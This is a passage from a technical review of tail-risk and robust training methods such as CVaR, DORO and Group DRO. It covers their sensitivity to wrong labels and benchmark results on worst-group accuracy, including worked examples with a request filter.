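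*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts into noise, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of input missing from the test set. Noise usually makes the forecasts too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature can make the forecasts too high or too low, and missing kinds of input make them too low.

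In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid. About 0.15% of layouts contain many traps, and the common layouts contain none. A test set of 96 layouts has no trap layout about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has at least one about 94% of the time. The agent's scores on ordinary layouts give little indication of how it handles traps.

The same bias appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

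Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by training it until forecasts from small test sets match its worst results on large ones. In the grid experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while simply training the agent to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, their method cut the error by a factor of about 60, while training that directly reduced leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. However, the training sets must already contain the rare kinds of input, and they tested the models only on new examples of those kinds.

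## What do outliers and wrong labels do to tail-focused training?

When a model has learned the right answer to a case but the label is wrong, its loss on that case is high. A tail objective therefore gives wrong labels much more weight than an average does. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses. They get 2% of the weight in the average, 40% in CVaR at α = 5%, and all of it when α is 2% or less. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, they can make up as much as ε/α of the tail, or all of it when ε is at least α.

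This can change what the model learns to predict. Suppose a two-class model trains on inputs for which the same class is always right, but a random 2% of the labels name the other class. The model can't tell which labels are wrong, so it gives the right class the same probability p every time. Its cross-entropy is −ln p on the correct labels and −ln(1 − p) on the wrong ones. The value of p that minimizes CVaR is 1 − 0.02/α, or 50% if that is higher:

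| Tail fraction α | Wrong labels in the tail | Best probability for the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 100% | 50% |

If α is at most twice the share of wrong labels, the model scores best by giving both classes 50%, so it learns nothing about the right answer.

Wrong labels also distort expected-cost training, because a large cost weight multiplies their effect. In the request filter example, a dangerous miss costs 5,000 and a needless refusal costs 1. Suppose a fraction e of some kind of harmless request is mislabeled "dangerous". According to the labels, answering these requests costs 5,000e on average and refusing them costs 1 − e. Refusing costs less when e exceeds 1 in 5,001, so a labeling error rate of just over 0.02% makes cost-weighted ERM refuse all requests of that kind.

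### Removing hard examples from COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues developed DORO after finding that DRO performed poorly on real data. They first looked for the cause in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another crime within two years. They trained small neural networks on data from 5,049 people using ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. They measured accuracy overall and on whichever of four overlapping groups (white people, everyone else, men and women) had the lowest accuracy.

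Both tail methods were less accurate than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Because their losses still fell steadily, Zhai and colleagues ruled out an optimization failure and suspected outliers in the data. To test this, they trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and retrained on the rest. They did this five times, removing 1,000 examples, about a fifth of the data. The tail methods were accurate and stable when trained on the remaining examples. When the researchers flipped 20% of these labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, but the tail methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

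The flipped labels show that label errors can cause this damage, because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. The removals are weaker evidence. Reoffending is hard to predict, and ERM was right about only 69% of people, so many of the removed examples may have been correct records of less likely outcomes. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove good examples and keep bad ones.

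In fact, the same pattern could appear without any wrong labels in the original data. Suppose that every person has a 31% chance of doing the less likely thing, and that all 1,000 removed examples are such cases. With α = 50%, the setting that Zhai and colleagues chose for CVaR on COMPAS, the formula above gives:

| Training data | Examples with the less likely outcome | Their share of the tail | Best probability for the likelier outcome |
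|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 62% | 50% |
| After removing 1,000 | 14% | 28% | 72% |
| After flipping 20% of labels | 28% | 57% | 50% |

The tail objective fails, recovers and fails again, as it did in the experiment. Probabilities near 50% could also explain why accuracy jumped while the losses fell smoothly, because a tiny change can then reverse the model's answers.

### The DORO method

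DORO trims the data within each training step instead of removing examples for good. The user chooses a share ε to trim, and each step for CVaR goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute every loss.
2. Discard the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses.
3. Find the CVaR threshold for the remaining examples.
4. Take a gradient step on the remaining losses above the threshold.

The model therefore trains on hard examples, but not the hardest ones. With a batch of 400, ε = 0.5% and α = 20%, each step discards the two hardest examples and trains on about the next 80. In the list of 100 losses used earlier, trimming 1% removes the loss of 50 and lowers the CVaR at 5% from 11.6 to 2, whether the 50 came from a wrong label or a real harm.

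Zhai and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where ε is at least as large as the true contamination. With unlimited data, the CVaR on clean cases of the model that minimizes the DORO objective exceeds the lowest possible CVaR by at most

(2σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ is the root mean square of the model's loss on clean cases. If the losses have thinner tails, the bound shrinks faster as ε falls.

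This bound is informative only when ε is well below α. A model's CVaR can never exceed σ/√α, and the bound is larger than that once ε is more than about a quarter of α. If 2% of labels are wrong, the guarantee is therefore uninformative at any α below about 8%. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) also point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that the guarantee applies to the exact minimizer of the objective, and that there is no proof that DORO's training steps find a model close to it.

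Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on two larger datasets, each with 16 overlapping groups. The tasks were to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces (CelebA) and to identify toxic online comments (CivilComments).

| Method | CelebA, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, overall accuracy | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
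| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 83.9% | 67.8% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 82.2% | 68.3% | 90.1% | 67.2% |

On CelebA, trimming raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy by nearly 6 points and restored most of the overall accuracy that CVaR had lost. Its other worst-group gains are similar to or smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Trimming also made training steadier in a comparison on CelebA at α = 10%, where the standard deviation of CVaR's overall accuracy across passes over the data fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, though ERM's was only 0.7.

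These results depend on group labels. DORO doesn't use them in training, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the settings and which of the models saved during training to keep. When they instead kept the CelebA model with the highest overall validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 45.4% for CVaR with DORO and 45.8% for ERM. They describe choosing a model without group labels as an open problem.

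Trimming 0.5% of the training photographs worked best on CelebA, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture that this is close to the dataset's true noise level. They inferred this from accuracy and did not check the labels. The smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training photographs, so trimming 0.5% could discard more than half of that group. Worst-group accuracy rose, which suggests that most of the discarded photographs came from other groups.

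### Coherence and robustness in finance

Finance researchers had a similar dispute about how much a few extreme data points should affect an estimate of risk. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) studied both steps of measuring risk, estimating the distribution of losses and computing a risk measure from it. They found a conflict between subadditivity, one of the four coherence axioms, and robustness to changes in the data. When estimated from historical losses, CVaR was less robust than VaR.

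They used the statistician Frank Hampel's definition of robustness. An estimate is robust if small changes to the distribution can't change it much, and moving a tiny share of cases to any value counts as a small change. As shown earlier, a single extreme loss in the list of 100 losses can raise the CVaR at 5% without limit but leaves the VaR at 2.

The ordinary average fails this test too, because one extreme loss can raise it without limit. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) stress this point in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*. No coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses, including expected cost, can pass the test. Hampel's definition therefore gives no reason to prefer the average to CVaR.

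Krätschmer and colleagues also argue that the test is wrong for risk measures. Two distributions can be close by Hampel's standard and still have completely different tails, so a measure that passes must be almost insensitive to the tail. They cite the financial crisis as evidence of how badly such a measure can understate risk. They object to sorting measures into robust and non-robust, and propose an index instead. It runs from 0, for measures that are fully sensitive to the tail, to infinity, for measures that are robust in Hampel's sense.

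Their approach depends on measuring changes by Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. By this measure, moving 1% of cases from 0.1 to 5,000 is a large change, about 50. A Wasserstein change of d alters the mean by at most d and CVaR by at most d/α. Both are therefore continuous in Wasserstein distance, although CVaR at 5% can be 20 times as sensitive as the mean. Mulumudi and colleagues print the factor for CVaR as 1/(1 − α), but their own definition of CVaR implies 1/α.

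Exponential tilting is not continuous in this sense. Suppose all losses are zero, and then the loss on one case in a million rises to 400. The loss distribution moves by 0.0004 in Wasserstein distance and the CVaR at 5% rises by 0.008, but the tilted value at γ = 0.1 rises from 0 to 262.

VaR can also lose its robustness when someone minimizes it. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) studies this problem and opens with Goodhart's law, which says that measures become unreliable when people use them as targets. Someone who minimizes VaR at 5% may choose a model with an estimated loss of 10,000 on 4.9% of cases and zero on the rest, because its estimated VaR is 0. If the true share is 5.1%, the VaR is 10,000, whereas the CVaR rises only from 9,800 to 10,000.

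### Newer methods and their guarantees

Mulumudi and colleagues propose a CVaR estimator that caps the excess losses in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and averages them by median-of-means. If the average of L^(1+λ) is at most M on clean data, contamination adds an error of order

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · ε^(λ/(1+λ)).

This formula comes from balancing two sources of error. If losses are capped at B, a fraction ε of corrupted examples can change the average by at most εB, and the cap lowers the average of the real losses by at most M/B^λ. These two bounds are equal when B = (M/ε)^(1/(1+λ)), which gives an error of the stated size before dividing by α.

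Mulumudi and colleagues show that no method can reduce the dependence on ε without stronger assumptions. That limits how small α can be. Ignoring constant factors, the error is (ε/α)^(λ/(1+λ)) times the highest CVaR that these losses allow, which is (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)). With ε = 2%, α = 10% and λ = 1, the error is 45% of the highest possible CVaR. When ε equals α, it is 100%. The estimator is also impractical for large models, because it compares candidate models across a fine grid of parameter values.

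Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas give an efficient algorithm, but for a different objective. They let an adversary inspect the clean training data and replace a fraction ε of it with anything. The model must then perform well when the inputs at deployment have shifted by an average distance of up to ρ. For linear models with suitable losses, such as logistic regression, the worst-case loss under these shifts equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights. The gradients must still be computed from corrupted data, so the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the mean to limit how far corrupted inputs can pull each update.

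The resulting error is proportional to the square root of the contamination rate, so cutting contamination from 2% to 0.5% halves it. The bound doesn't grow with the number of input features, although the amount of data required does. It holds when the clean inputs have a bounded spread, with no assumption about the labels.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) allow for both kinds of change at once in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*. They measure the distance between two distributions after ignoring the fraction ε of cases that would have to move furthest, and then minimize the worst average loss within a given distance of the data. The adversary may only use distributions with a bounded spread, so it can't put much weight on extremely distant inputs. If the best model's loss changes at a rate of at most G as the inputs change, the chosen model's expected loss exceeds the best possible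 by an amount of order

G · (ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the number of input features. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. At ε = 2%, the term √(dε) is 0.45 for 10 features and 4.5 for 1,000. If the best model's loss depends on only a few combinations of the features, the number of combinations replaces d.

Li and colleagues object that this method does not trim suspicious examples. As ρ goes to zero, its objective becomes a variant of CVaR with a tail fraction of 1 − ε. If ε = 2%, it averages the worst 98% of losses, which drops the easiest examples and keeps the likely outliers. Any protection against outliers must then come from the limit on spread.

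Neither of the last two methods gives much extra weight to the highest losses. They protect against corrupted data and small shifts in the inputs, but they don't address the conflict between ignoring outliers and emphasizing rare harms.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Lee and colleagues describe two opposite approaches to choosing training examples. Some methods train on the examples with the lowest losses, on the assumption that the others have wrong labels or are too hard to help. In one such method, two networks train together, and each selects low-loss examples for the other. Other methods concentrate on high-loss examples to improve accuracy or speed up training. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging only the lowest losses limits the influence of any single outlier, which the ordinary mean does not do.

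Holland and Hamada (2024) describe the same split in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent* and show that emphasizing hard cases can fail when conditions change. They studied SharpDRO, a method that gives extra weight to the image-corruption levels with the highest losses. Its developers had tested it only on large networks, using data in which the hardest images were also the rarest. When Holland and Hamada retested it on simpler models, its performance dropped sharply.

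Zhai and colleagues prove that some datasets are consistent with both assumptions, so no learning method can choose correctly between them. Suppose model A has a loss of 100 on 1% of the training examples and zero on the rest, while model B has a loss of 5 on every example. The contamination may be as high as 1%. At α = 10%, the two possibilities are:

| | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
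| The losses of 100 are real | 10 | 5 | B |
| The losses of 100 come from bad data | 0 | 5 | A |

The training data are identical in both rows, so any rule that picks one of the models gets a CVaR that is 5 higher than necessary in one row.

The average has the same problem on a smaller scale. A's expected cost is 1 if the losses are real and 0 if they aren't, so A is better than B in both rows. If B's constant loss were 0.5, the choice would again depend on whether the losses are real, but a wrong choice would raise expected cost by only 0.5.

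Trimming high-loss examples can remove the rare catastrophic cases that the training is meant to address. Suppose a filter's training set has 100,000 requests, of which ten seek help with a weapon and 1,000 are harmless but mislabeled "dangerous". Early in training, the filter gives all 1,010 the same probability of being dangerous. With cost weights, they have the highest losses in the dataset, and because those losses are equal, a trimming rule can't separate the real weapon requests from the mislabeled ones. Discarding 1% of the data, to match the number of wrong labels, removes 9.9 of the ten weapon requests on average. Trimming a much smaller share would keep most of the ten, but also most of the wrong labels.

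### Relabeling the tail

Asking experts to check the highest-loss examples adds information that the training data lack about which labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 200 with wrong labels, and all 200 are among the 500 highest losses. Checking those 500 can find every wrong label, while checking 500 at random would find about ten. Unlike trimming, relabeling also keeps the real catastrophes in the training data.

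The experts' corrections help even if they miss some wrong labels. If they correct 180 of the 200, contamination falls from 2% to 0.2%. The remaining errors can then make up at most 4% of the tail at α = 5%, down from 40%, though they could still make up 20% of it at α = 1%. DORO's guarantee also becomes informative at any α above about 0.8%, instead of about 8%.

The losses used to choose which examples to check should come from a model that was not trained on those examples. A large network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, so both can end up with a low loss. To avoid this, a developer can split the data into ten parts and rank the examples in each part by their loss under a model trained on the other nine.

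Relabeling the tail misses wrong labels that match the model's predictions. If a weapon request is labeled "harmless" and the filter allows it, the recorded loss is close to zero, so the example never reaches the tail. This is the most dangerous kind of labeling error for such a filter, and finding it requires checking low-loss examples too, especially on dangerous topics.

Checking a random sample also gives an estimate of the contamination, which most of these methods need. If experts check 1,000 random labels and find 20 wrong, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. Nietert and colleagues show that their method can achieve its best guarantee only if the user knows, at least roughly, the size of the input shifts and either ε or the spread of the clean data.

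Relabeling does not remove examples from the tail when their labels are correct but the outcomes are unpredictable, as they may be for many people in COMPAS. Duchi and colleagues propose an objective better suited to this problem, which averages the loss over the possible outcomes for each input before selecting the worst cases.

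## Has tail-risk training reduced errors on rare subgroups?

Training on the cases with the highest individual losses has reduced errors on rare subgroups in some experiments, usually by a few percentage points, and increased them in others. Methods that balance classes or groups have raised accuracy by more on average. Researchers usually measure worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the predefined subgroup where it is least accurate.

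Waterbirds is a standard test of errors on rare subgroups. It contains pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and only 56 show water birds on land. A model can get a low average loss by relying on the background, but it then fails on water birds on land.

More imbalance makes this worse. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, consider a feature that always matches the label in one group and always contradicts it in another. They prove that as the first group's share of the training data grows, the gap between the two groups' losses never shrinks for the model with the lowest average loss. In a related simulation where the majority groups made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN, a pretrained model for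 tabular data, had an accuracy of about 66% averaged over four equally weighted groups but only 31% on the worst group.

### Methods that use groups

Group DRO minimizes the average loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; Z), given that Z is in group g],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Its adversary can reweight only whole groups, as Hu and colleagues proposed in 2018. Each training step works as follows:

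1. Compute the average loss L_g of every group.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on Σ q_g L_g.

If η is 0.1 and one group's average loss is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by 10.5% per step. If the losses don't change, the ratio grows tenfold in about 23 steps.

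Sagawa and colleagues brought this method to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). At first it did little, because their networks fitted nearly all the training data under either objective, and reweighting has little effect in that case, as explained earlier. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points once they combined Group DRO with much stronger regularization, either a large penalty on the network's weights or early stopping. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee high test accuracy on them.

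The same work later adds C/√n_g to the loss for a group with n_g examples, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than on training data. With C = 5, the value Kim and colleagues use, this adds 0.67 to the loss for the 56 water birds on land and 0.08 to the loss for the 3,498 land birds on land.

Simpler methods balance the data, either by drawing examples from every group equally often or by weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on balanced data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a group-balanced part of the validation set for this retraining.

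These methods normally need someone to label the groups. GEORGE (2020) estimates the groups instead. It trains a network with ERM, clusters each class's examples by the network's internal features, and runs Group DRO on the clusters.

### Methods that use only individual losses

Neither CVaR training, which this literature calls CVaR-DRO, nor Just Train Twice needs groups. Just Train Twice trains a model with ERM, gives more weight to the training examples that this model got wrong, and trains again.

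The problem with both is that a rare group may supply only a small share of the high losses. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and a model errs on 40% of the group and 5% of everything else. The group's errors are then 0.4% of all cases and the other errors are 4.95%, so more than nine tenths of the extra weight goes to cases outside the group. Group DRO would instead put the weight on the whole group, including the members that the model already gets right.

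### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest controlled comparison of these methods. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm and reran the best one three times.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, when the groups are unknown during both training and validation. In this setting, Group DRO treats each class as a group, and DFR balances classes.

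| Dataset | ERM | CVaR-DRO | Group DRO over classes | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA (hair color in photographs of faces) | 57.6 | 60.2 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 63.2 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 66.4 | 48.2 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on new backgrounds) | 76.8 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
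| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 35.0 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| MIMICNotes (deaths, from clinical notes) | 80.4 | 65.6 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 50.2 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| Living17 (living things) | 27.7 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average | 59.9 | 57.8 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

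CVaR training did better than ERM on five datasets and worse on seven. It gained 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 8.5 on CheXpert, but lost 18.2 on MultiNLI and 14.8 on MIMICNotes. CVaR's average was lower than ERM's only because of those two losses, and on the other ten datasets it averaged 0.9 points higher. Just Train Twice averaged 60.1%, about the same as ERM.

The average gains of the other two methods also depend on a few datasets. CheXpert accounts for 60% of the net improvement from Group DRO, and without it the average gain falls from 4.6 points to 2.0. For DFR, more than 90% of the net improvement comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert.

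### Choosing the final model

Different training settings and stopping times produce different versions of a model, and a developer has to choose which one to keep. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for this choice with an ideal rule that picks the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. Keeping the version with the highest overall validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracy that was 15.0 points below the ideal rule's on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert. Keeping the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class reduced the average gap to 1.8 points. The difference between these two rules is several times the 2-point difference between ERM and CVaR in the table above, for which Yang and colleagues used the worst-class rule.

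Knowing the groups at this stage can matter even more for methods that ignore them in training. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, give worst-group accuracies for models chosen with and without group labels:

| Dataset | ERM, with labels | CVaR, without | CVaR, with | Just Train Twice, without | Just Train Twice, with |
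|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 51.0 | 69.3 |
| MultiNLI | 69.5 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 72.6 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) | 72.1 | 38.3 | 76.2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| GRACE (records of heart patients) | 93.3 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 67.2 | 90.2 |

The results without labels on the first four datasets are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so only the two clinical datasets provide new evidence in that setting. The labeled results for Just Train Twice on those four datasets come from its original paper, and differences in the code may explain part of the jump.

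On MIMIC-IV, CVaR training scored 34 points below ERM or 4 points above it, depending only on how the researchers chose the final model. When they used group labels to choose it, CVaR beat ERM by 4 to 6 points on four of the six datasets. These results can count as successes for CVaR, but someone had to identify the groups first. Balanced softmax, which adjusts for class frequencies without targeting the tail, reached 76.1% accuracy on MIMIC-IV with labels, almost the same as CVaR.

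GRACE shows that the worst-group accuracy of a CVaR model can vary widely with the group labels used to select it. When Gourabathina and colleagues selected the model using labels for age alone, its worst-group accuracy was 47.5%, far below the results with either no labels or all of them.

### Comparisons since 2025

In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CivilComments. They used the same fixed text features for every objective, which removes differences in how networks learn features. Each of the 16 groups combines an identity mentioned in a comment with that comment's label.

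| Objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO with added contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 21 points, its largest gain in any of these comparisons, though Group DRO raised it by twice as much. ERM's 2.2% accuracy on the worst group probably means the classifier labeled almost every comment harmless, since toxic comments are a minority in this dataset. Almost any method that gives toxic comments more weight would improve on that, and the comparison does not include ERM with balanced classes. The last row is Chen and colleagues' own method, which applies Group DRO to the bulk of the data and adds a penalty for the highest loss found there.

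They also tested CVaR on house prices, training on the eastern half of California and testing in the far west. The average error over the worst 2% of houses was $272,000 with CVaR and $277,000 with ERM. Over all houses, the average error was higher with CVaR, at $130,000 compared with $127,000 with ERM.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ERM had worst-group accuracies close to zero, and DRO without groups was sometimes worse. Group DRO partly solved this problem.

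The most recent evidence, from October 2026, comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied tabular foundation models. These models learn from many tables in advance, then classify a new case by comparing it with labeled examples. In TabPFN, the probability of a class is the model's total attention on examples of that class. Kim and colleagues estimated groups by clustering, as in GEORGE, and used Group DRO to train a small network that changes how attention is distributed. This network has 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model. For a typical minority-group case in their simulation, the share of attention on examples from its own group rose from 23% before the training to 56% afterwards.

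They tested the method on five datasets, with tasks such as predicting income, credit defaults and online purchases. Combining each attribute, such as sex or age, with the label gives four groups. The table shows the result for the worst of the four, averaged over attributes and datasets. The figures in the first CVaR row and in the chi-squared and Just Train Twice rows come from a 2025 benchmark by Tong and colleagues.

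| Model | Training | Group information | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ERM | None | 44.7% |
| Small network | CVaR-DRO | None | 45.6% |
| Small network | Just Train Twice | None | 47.2% |
| Small network | Chi-squared DRO | None | 47.8% |
| Small network | Group DRO (GEORGE) | Estimated | 62.9% |
| Small network | Group DRO | True | 71.8% |
| TabPFN | No further training | None | 47.9% |
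| TabPFN | ERM on the 8,320 parameters | None | 47.3% |
| TabPFN | Group DRO on the 8,320 parameters | Estimated | 72.6% |
| TabPFN | Group DRO on the 8,320 parameters | True | 73.7% |

CVaR training beat ERM on three of the five datasets and by less than 1 point on average. On US census data it was ahead by 2.6 points when the training and test data came from the same state, and behind by 1.7 points when they came from different states.

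Estimated groups raised TabPFN's worst-group accuracy by nearly 25 points, almost as much as true groups did. But the estimates can be wrong. When Kim and colleagues trained on income data from Massachusetts and tested on data from Michigan, estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%, while true groups raised it to 76.4%. GEORGE's average also fell from 63.8% to 44.0% when it used four clusters per class instead of two.

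### Group information or the tail objective?

One explanation for this record is that the gains come from knowing the groups and balancing the data, and that concentrating on high losses adds little. In the cleanest test, Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with different objectives. Chi-squared DRO, which reweights individual examples, reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% at the mildest of four strengths and between 37% and 38% at the other three, all below ERM's 47.3%. Group DRO reached 72.6%.

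Balancing can also improve worst-group accuracy without a tail objective. TabICL, another tabular model, had a worst-group accuracy of 47.5% on the five datasets. This rose to 72.0% when researchers gave it labeled examples with equal numbers from each true group, without further training. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Group DRO over classes, which searches for the worst class, scored only slightly higher than drawing each class equally often. The averages were 64.5% and 64.3%, and the CheXpert scores were 74.7% and 74.3%.

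A short calculation shows what balancing does. Suppose a rare class makes up a share π of the data and a model gives it probability p for some input. Under ERM the best answer is the rare class if p is above 50%. Balancing multiplies errors on the rare class by 1/π and errors on the common class by 1/(1 − π), so the rare class becomes the best answer if

p/π > (1 − p)/(1 − π), which means p > π.

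With π = 10%, the threshold drops from 50% to 10%. Setting the cost of missing the rare class at 9 and the cost of a false alarm at 1 would have the same effect. Class balancing therefore minimizes an expected cost, with weights based on class frequencies rather than on the harm errors do.

The CheXpert results fit this account. Gourabathina and colleagues report that ERM had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%. A network whose last layer was retrained on balanced classes had a lower overall accuracy, 79.3%, but a higher worst-group accuracy, 74.6%. CVaR training was worse than this balanced network on both measures, at 73.7% overall and 50.2% for the worst group.

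Balancing helps with only some kinds of rare group. Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the main cause of the problem and measured the effect of balancing the last layer. It added 8.1 points where an irrelevant feature, such as the background, predicted the label, and 11.9 points where some classes were rare. It added nothing where the groups were rare for other reasons, though balancing the data used to learn the network's features added 1.1 points. Both kinds of balancing did slightly worse than ERM where the test groups were missing from the training data. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

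When Kim and colleagues retrained all of TabPFN with class weights, its worst-group accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 48.0% without them, so class weights alone do not explain the gain from Group DRO. Part of that gain may come from model selection, because they kept the version with the highest accuracy on its worst estimated group.

CVaR also did well on CivilComments when Gourabathina and colleagues revealed only one identity, such as "Muslim", for model selection and then tested on all identities. Averaged over three choices of identity, worst-group accuracy was 48.0% for ERM, 56.4% for CVaR and 64.3% for Group DRO. The CVaR models lost only about 0.3 points of average accuracy, while Group DRO lost 3. But retraining the last layer on balanced classes did better than CVaR, reaching 62.5%, and achieved most of Group DRO's gain over ERM without using groups in training.

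A more serious counterexample is Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, which gets large gains from individual losses. MARLA runs an ERM-trained model on a held-out fifth of the training data. It weights each of these examples in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label and γ sets how sharply the weight rises as p falls. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions.

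Without any group labels, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 78.2% on MIMIC-IV, well above ERM and CVaR. High losses can therefore reveal neglected groups. The restriction on the correction mattered a great deal. Retraining the whole last layer instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. It may also help that the losses come from examples the model could not memorize, and that no example can get more than e^γ times the weight of another, which limits the influence of wrong labels. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can still mislead the method, and that it works only if the failures lie along a few directions.

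Group labels protect only the groups on the list. Suppose a population consists of a majority of 90%, a known minority of 5% and an unnoticed minority of 5%. One model has error rates of 5%, 30% and 30% on these groups, and another has 10%, 15% and 45%. Group DRO over the first two groups selects the second model because its worst known error rate is 15% instead of 30%, but the error rate of the unnoticed group rises from 30% to 45%. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups includes at least one whose omission means that either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them is worse than ERM for the omitted group.

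### Worst-group accuracy and catastrophic cost

Worst-group accuracy takes no account of how much harm an error does or how common a group is. Suppose a request filter receives a million requests, 100 of which seek help with a weapon, and treat the weapon requests and the harmless requests as two groups. A needless refusal costs 1, and the last two columns give the total cost if each missed weapon request costs 5,000 or 50,000:

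| Filter | Weapon requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Worst-group accuracy | Cost at 5,000 per miss | Cost at 50,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 10% | 90% | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Q | 20% | 1% | 80% | 110,000 | 1,010,000 |
| R | 5% | 15% | 85% | 175,000 | 400,000 |

P has the highest worst-group accuracy whatever the costs are, but Q has the lowest cost when a miss costs 5,000, and R has the lowest when a miss costs 50,000. Balancing the two groups in training also ignores the actual costs. It treats a miss as 9,999 times as costly as a refusal only because weapon requests are 9,999 times rarer than other requests.

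P would also refuse about 100,000 harmless requests to stop 90 dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues found this kind of tradeoff in trained models. On representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, meaning a smaller share of the cases they assigned to that class belonged there. They consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

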